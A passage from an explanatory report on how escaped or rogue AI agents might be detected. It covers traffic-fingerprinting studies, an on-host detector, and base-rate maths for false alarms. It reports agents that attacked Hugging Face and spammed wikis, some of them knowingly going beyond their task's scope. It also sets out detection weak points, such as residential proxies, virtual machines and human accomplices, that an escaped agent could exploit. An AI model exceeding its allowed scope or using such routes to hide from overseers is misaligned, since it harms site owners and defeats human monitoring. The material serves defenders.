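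| Agents that left messages on four other services | Zenity Labs | Links in search indexes | Four months |
| OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites | Wikimedia Foundation | Its own investigation, after other disclosures | At least four months from the May traffic to publication |
| Skynet | Symantec | Contact with a honeypot | Unknown |

The two fastest discoveries came from people whose property the agents had broken into or cluttered. Others found the agents by searching for them or through a separate problem. A low-noise agent's clients may get the work they paid for, and the agent pays its host rent, so neither has a similar reason to investigate.

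Faster detection also didn't mean better understanding. The moderator of DSEWiki noticed the activity long before the researchers did but seems to have seen only spam. Hugging Face recognised that an AI system was attacking it but still needed OpenAI to establish whose system it was.

### Whose goals the agents pursued

Several people close to these incidents dislike the idea that the agents turned against anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI likewise said its models had acted only to solve the evaluation. Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it". Vishal Misra made a similar objection to the word "rogue".

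The evidence largely indicates that the agents' original goals came from people. People set the hacking exercises and the timed questions, and criminals wrote Skynet's instructions. But METR found that some agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside the scope of their task and joined in anyway, so the people who set an agent's goal didn't necessarily approve of its method.

The agents' goals also affect how far these cases apply to a quiet agent. OpenAI's agents were trying to finish a test and had little reason to stay unnoticed for months afterwards. They didn't have to please clients, keep up a false identity or save money for next month's server. An agent that had to do these things might be much more careful or make different mistakes.

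### Covert remote workers

North Korean IT workers do have a reason to stay unnoticed, because they take remote jobs under stolen or invented identities and pass much of their pay to a government under international sanctions. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced an eight-and-a-half-year prison sentence for Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, or roughly $55,000 per company. It ran for about three years, until investigators searched her home in October 2023.

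The employers sent company laptops to Chapman's house, where she kept them and connected them to the internet. The workers operated them from abroad. Prosecutors call such a place a laptop farm. Each worker appeared to the employer to be at home in Arizona.

For these jobs, a reputation check on the address would not have helped and might have reassured the employer, because the address belonged to an ordinary household with a good reputation. Spamhaus' Policy Blocklist often includes home connections, but it includes those of honest remote workers just as often.

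Most of the incriminating evidence was physical or financial. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home. She had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Wages for many supposed employees arrived at her address, and the income appeared in tax records under the names of real Americans who had never done the work.

A laptop farm makes the scheme cheaper to run but also concentrates the evidence in one building. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one case announced the same day, the workers allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024. Helpers in the United States had fitted the laptops with hardware that let someone control them remotely.

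In January 2025, the FBI advised employers to look for unauthorised remote-access software and unusual remote connections, and to compare applications for repeated contact details and résumé text. These checks require access to the company's laptops and personnel files, which a blocklist operator doesn't have.

One employer found out much faster because its new worker was noisy. KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen identity and an altered photograph. As soon as he received the company's laptop, it began to load malware. The security team saw the first alerts on the evening of 15 July and isolated the machine about 25 minutes later. He would not have triggered such alerts if he had simply started work.

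The two cases illustrate the difference between misconduct and noise. Chapman's scheme ran for years on a large scale while the workers mostly did their jobs, whereas KnowBe4's security software reacted to malware almost at once. Because both cases were discovered, we can't tell from them how many workers have kept their jobs without raising suspicion, or how long the most careful ones last.

Covert remote workers most resemble a quiet AI agent in their network connections and finances. Both can send ordinary web traffic, do acceptable work and receive payments under a false identity. In both cases, clients, banks, marketplaces and whoever checks identity documents are likely to have the useful evidence. An average of $55,000 per company would cover more than a year of model fees at the rate in the seven-model business test, though no agent in the earnings tests came close to earning that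 much.

Several of the physical signs that exposed the human workers may be missing when the worker is an AI agent. An agent that works through a freelance marketplace may never need a company laptop, a delivery address or a place to keep 90 computers. It also has no hidden location abroad from which to control a machine, so a search for remote-access tools on a client's equipment may find nothing.

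An agent, however, has to fake a face and voice for an interview or find work that doesn't require one, while a human applicant can appear on camera with somebody else's documents. An inference provider may also detect the agent from its prompts. If many copies worked at the same time, a marketplace might detect them from similar applications or unusually long hours.

An agent that paid someone to open accounts, attend interviews or keep a laptop at home could pass checks that it would fail alone. But investigators could trace the accomplice through their bank account and home address, as they did in Chapman's case.

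## Experiments in recognising AI agents from their traffic

A quiet agent can avoid every spam trap, but it has to connect to other people's websites to earn money. A website's operator might recognise it as an AI agent from the connection alone, even if it did nothing abusive. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested this from the website's side, and another tested a detector that runs on the same computer as the agent. All three groups looked for AI agents in general, so anyone searching for rogue agents would still have to pick out a very small number among many legitimate ones.

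### What a website can observe

When an agent uses a web browser to open a page on a freelance marketplace, the marketplace's server first receives the connection's source IP address. The marketplace can look up which network announces the address, whether that network serves data centres or homes, and whether a reputation service has flagged the address.

The browser and the server then use a protocol called TLS to agree on how to encrypt the connection. The browser first sends an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Programs differ in what they list and in what order, so the message often reveals which software sent it. A technique called JA4 condenses the message into a short code that the server can compare with the codes of known programs.

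Next, the browser requests the page and sends headers, which are short lines of information such as the browser's name and version and the user's preferred language. A program can write anything in a header, but a false header may contradict another header or the handshake.

Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read details such as the screen size, the number of processor cores and the browser's permissions. Together these form a browser fingerprint. Simple programs that only download pages never run the script, so a missing fingerprint suggests that the visitor is one of them.

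If the visitor stays longer, the server can also measure the intervals between requests, and the script can record mouse movements, key presses and scrolling.

Many different visitors can share an address or a handshake, because an address identifies a network and a handshake identifies a piece of software. Behaviour on the page is more specific to the agent, because it depends on how the agent reads the page and decides what to do.

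### Agents on decoy websites

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up ten versions of a decoy website about clocks, nine of which had defences against bots. They sent six AI agents to the sites, along with six older kinds of automated tool, and asked the agents to fill in a form. Some agents ran on the researchers' laptops and others in the cloud. The researchers also made 40 visits by hand for comparison. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, they started 1,449 visits, of which 1,383 produced usable data.

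They checked each visitor's address with a commercial reputation service, IPLocate.

| Agent | Autonomous systems it connected from | Addresses labelled as data centres | Addresses flagged for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent on the researchers' laptops | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Skyvern, in the cloud | 34 | 1% | 0% |
| Browser Use, in the cloud | 35 | 2% | 2% |
| Browser Use, in the cloud with its "stealth" mode | 3 | 98% | 98% |
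| ChatGPT Agent, in the cloud | 1 | 88% | 14% |

The two Browser Use rows come close to a small direct test of what address reputation reveals about an agent. The same company's agents had the same task in both cases, but IPLocate flagged almost none of their addresses on one route and almost all of them on the other. Stealth mode is supposed to make the agent harder to recognise, but it sent the traffic through data-centre addresses with bad reputations. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a mistake. Google and the web-security company Cloudflare had also blacklisted addresses in that group. Some of the sites' defences blocked the stealth agents, so a bad address can stop an agent.

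A good address can help automated traffic get through. One of Cloudflare's free tools let through simple download programs that openly identified themselves as automated. The researchers found that the tool blocked only traffic from known data centres, and they had run the programs from laptops on a university network.

They then trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit. They used 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

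| Evidence given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Address and network | 59.6% |
| TLS handshake | 45.4% |
| Address, network and handshake | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The IP address was moderately useful because each cloud company tended to use its own set of networks. It could not distinguish the agents on the researchers' laptops from each other or from the researchers. The handshake often couldn't either, because those agents used the same browser a person would.

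The browser fingerprint worked in large part because of quirks in particular products. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, and Skyvern always reported 32 processor cores. One tool's stealth mode returned a permission setting that doesn't exist in the standard. Such details identify a product very reliably until its maker changes them, and the researchers saw several tools change during the four-month study.

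Recognising an agent also does not guarantee that defences will stop it. The classifier could identify OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, but these two agents got past all nine sets of defences when they used the model Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers left the sites open to the public for most of the four months and recorded the visits. Most of this traffic came from search engines, crawlers and security scanners, and the classifier found no clear match with any of the six agents. This is weak evidence about how common such agents are, because the sites were unadvertised and had nothing an agent would want. All the successful identifications were therefore of visits that the researchers had arranged themselves.

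### Residential proxies and the exit address

Fayolle and colleagues attribute Skyvern's and Browser Use's clean addresses to residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from a household. Both companies advertise such proxies in the United States. Skyvern's roughly 200 visits came from 34 autonomous systems, though its browsers were running in the cloud. The researchers conclude that this makes addresses less informative on their own.

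A website sees only the exit address, the last one the traffic passes through before it arrives, so that is the only address it can report to a blocklist. Suppose a marketplace concludes that a visitor is a rogue agent and reports the address. If the agent used a residential proxy, the reported address belongs to a household's connection, and the marketplace has no record of the address of the rented server the agent runs on. Listing the reported address would affect the household while the agent carried on from another exit.

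The exit address can also mislead when traffic doesn't pass through a household connection. ChatGPT Agent's traffic always arrived from Cloudflare's network. If a rogue agent on a rented server used a cloud company's browser, websites would likewise see the browser company's address instead of the server's. A website would have to ask that company which customer had used the browser.

A residential exit is weak evidence of bad intent, since Skyvern and Browser Use openly sell the service to ordinary customers. It also hides only the address, because the proxy passes on the browser's own handshake. The classifier therefore still identified the cloud agents perfectly from the address and handshake together. A website's operator could recognise the software without knowing where it was running.

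### Six agents and thirty people

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what visitors do on the page. The study, first posted in June 2026 and later revised to cover newer models, compares six agent systems: AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern. Each system visited a test website 30 times, with the same instructions each time. Thirty human volunteers did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers each visited the site 30 times.

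The website had seven pages with small puzzles. On one, a button appeared only when the mouse pointer was over a panel. On another, the hidden labels in the page's code didn't match the text on the answer buttons, so a visitor reading the code might choose a different answer from one reading the screen.

| Evidence | Visitors to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | Agents, people and crawlers | 85.7% |
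| TLS handshake and connection settings | Agents, people and crawlers | 76.7% |
| Request headers | Agents, people and crawlers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | Agents and people | 100% |
| All of these | Agents and people | 100% |

The last two tests left out the crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour.

Behaviour worked so well because the agents handled pages differently. Skyvern put text into a form without pressing any keys, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed each character and moved the mouse from one click to the next. Only AutoGen and Browser Use pressed the button that appeared under the pointer.

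The perfect score may be partly specific to these puzzles. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last task in all 30 runs, and the classifier's data included which pages a visitor had opened. An ordinary sign-up form would produce much less variation. Kang and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on the site's design and how much interaction it records.

Another weakness of the network evidence is that it may partly reflect the computers used. All 30 volunteers used the researchers' laptop, to keep their personal addresses out of the records, so the "human" handshake in the data may be partly that of a single computer. The order in which agents listed encryption methods, one of the most stable differences between them, probably depended on the processor of the machine they ran on, so it could change if a rogue agent moved to a different server. When the researchers removed the features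 most likely to identify a machine, the handshake and header results got slightly worse, but the combined score stayed at 100%.

Recognition also takes time. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score was just over 60%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 100%. A marketplace where an agent works every day could collect far more evidence than a site it visits once.

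The sample of 30 people was also small. The classifier mistook none of them for an agent, but a detector that wrongly flagged 9% of people would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on 30. A perfect result on 30 people rules out only false-alarm rates above roughly 10%, and that assumes the volunteers were typical of the site's visitors. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 people without an error.

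### Known products and unknown agents

Both classifiers assign each visit to one of a fixed set of categories. They learned to recognise each product from examples and then identified further visits by the same products. They would presumably assign an agent built from unfamiliar software to whichever category it resembled most, possibly "human", but neither study tested an agent that was missing from the training data.

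An escaped agent might well use a known product, since writing a new browser tool would be extra work. A website could then identify the product but still not know who was running it. A company's authorised purchasing assistant and a rogue agent could both use Browser Use, with the same handshake, headers and way of filling in forms. The labels in these studies name the software and don't indicate whether an agent is rogue.

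An agent with a reason to hide might also try to imitate a person. Kang and colleagues argue that a convincing imitation would have to be consistent at every layer, which would take a lot of resources, but they leave testing this to later work. Fayolle and colleagues provide some support, finding that stealth modes often introduced contradictions that made an agent easier to detect. Their result covers the stealth features of a few products in early 2026, and doesn't apply to an agent that uses an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer, which has less to disguise.

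### Detection from inside the computer

A detector on the agent's own computer can identify which program opens each connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes one built for companies that want to find AI agents their employees use without permission. It runs hourly on Windows and compares connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It also checks whether a program that contacts one of these services runs commands on the computer, since agents typically do both.

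To test whether behaviour alone was enough to identify agents, the researchers wrote "behavioural twins" of some of them. One agent script contacted an AI model every five seconds and ran harmless commands in between. Its twin ran the same code but contacted a public index of software packages. Two rules that ignored the identity of the remote service flagged all three twins, but both rules also flagged a routine software installation.

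The full detector flagged none of the nine harmless programs and found all 12 test agents in at least three of five runs. The researchers say these results apply to their test setup, not to a wider population. They used a single workstation and artificial agents, corrected the detector after seeing some of its mistakes, and scanned within seconds of each agent starting.

Later scans did worse. For AI services that share addresses with other websites, the detector relies on the computer's temporary record of recent name lookups. In the researchers' tests, it could no longer identify any of these connections after about five minutes. It detected an intermittently active agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary, and one inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer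 running on the real one.

A hosting company is in much the same position as the detector in that last case. Many rented servers are virtual machines, and the company can see their network traffic and processor load but not the programs running inside them. The customer, here the agent, controls the inside of the machine and would have to install any detector that runs there. Canale and Soulis concede that such a detector "cannot win against a determined local administrator".

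The detector would be more useful against an agent that runs unnoticed on somebody else's computer. The computer's owner could install the detector, and if nobody is supposed to run an AI agent on that machine, any agent it found would be worth investigating. It could even find an agent with its own model, if the model used a known program or connection point on the machine.

Network operators can try to recognise an agent from the size and timing of its encrypted traffic, without access to the computer it runs on. Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint, a system that identified which agent had produced a traffic recording with an F1 score of 0.866. But somebody must capture the traffic along its route and train models on known agents, and the result again shows which product is running, not whether anyone authorised its use.

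### How many alarms would be correct

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. The following assumptions make it possible to estimate how large this effect would be for rogue agents:

- 1,000,000 rented servers run AI agents.
- 100 of those agents are rogue, a base rate of 0.01%.
- A detector catches 95% of the rogue agents.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

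Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The detector is also better suited to the task than those in the experiments, because it separates rogue agents from legitimate ones. A perfect detector of AI agents in general would flag all one million servers, and only 0.01% of its alarms would be for rogue agents.

The assumed detector catches 95 of the 100 rogue agents. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.9%. In general, if S is the share of rogue agents caught, F the share of legitimate agents wrongly flagged and B the base rate:

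precision = (S × B) / (S × B + F × (1 − B))

With a base rate this low, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share caught. Raising the share caught from 95% to 100% would add five correct alarms and leave the 9,999 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate agent in 10,500. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test more than 31,000 legitimate agents without a false alarm. Measuring the share caught would be even harder, because there is no known escaped agent to test on.

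A blocklist with a precision of 0.9% would cut off more than 100 legitimate servers for every rogue one, which is far too many. The detector might still help an investigator, because about one in 106 of the servers it flags has a rogue agent, compared with one in 10,000 overall. If each flagged server took an hour to check, one person could check them all in roughly five working years. A large hosting company or a group of blocklist operators could pay for that work, provided that an hour with the available records was enough to tell a rogue agent from a legitimate one.

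### Adding a second signal

Requiring two different signals before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. Suppose a second signal also catches 95% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first signal's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 rogue agents that the first signal caught, and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate agents that the first signal wrongly flagged. Precision would rise to about 47%, but five more rogue agents would be missed.

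The improvement depends almost entirely on the two signals being independent. In the next table, the second signal still catches 95% of the rogue agents that the first one caught, but it repeats more of the first signal's mistakes.

| Share of the first signal's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
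| 50% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Real signals tend to be wrong about the same agents because they often have a common cause. An honest company's agent on a cloud server has a data-centre address and may also send the headers of a browser running without a screen. Both come from running on a server, so treating them as separate reasons for suspicion counts the same fact twice. Checking the same agent again a week later has a similar problem, because a legitimate agent that looks odd today will probably still look odd then.

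The experiments contain examples of such overlap. In Canale and Soulis's test, the two behavioural rules raised the same four false alarms, so requiring both would have removed none of them. This was predictable, since one rule is a looser version of the other. In Kang and colleagues' study, the handshake and the headers each had an F1 score of zero for identifying Gemini. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT have almost identical connections, so checking a second feature of the connection didn't help. Behaviour on the page separated them because it doesn't depend on the connection.

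Signals from different organisations might overlap less. A marketplace can see how a freelancer works and communicates, while a hosting company can see how a customer signed up and pays. Both signals could still be wrong about the same agent, for instance a legitimate one whose owner values privacy and gives both companies as little information as possible. Someone would also have to connect the marketplace account with the server, which is difficult if the marketplace sees only a residential exit address.

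### If rogue agents were rarer or more common

The assumed number of rogue agents, 100, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The next table varies this number but keeps the million servers and the same quality of detection.

| Rogue agents per million | Precision with one signal | Precision with two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 8% |
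| 100 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 99% |

The same detector could therefore be useless while escaped agents are very rare, but become quite effective after they have spread. If there are no rogue agents, every alarm is false, however many signals support it.

An investigator can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. Suppose 10,000 of the million servers belong to hosts that don't check their customers' identities, and half of the 100 rogue agents rent there. Applying the original single signal to those servers alone would find about 48 rogue agents and raise about 100 false alarms, a precision of 32%. The investigator could therefore use a host's practices to decide where to look, but not as proof about any particular customer. The search would miss the other 50 rogue agents, which rent from hosts that do check.
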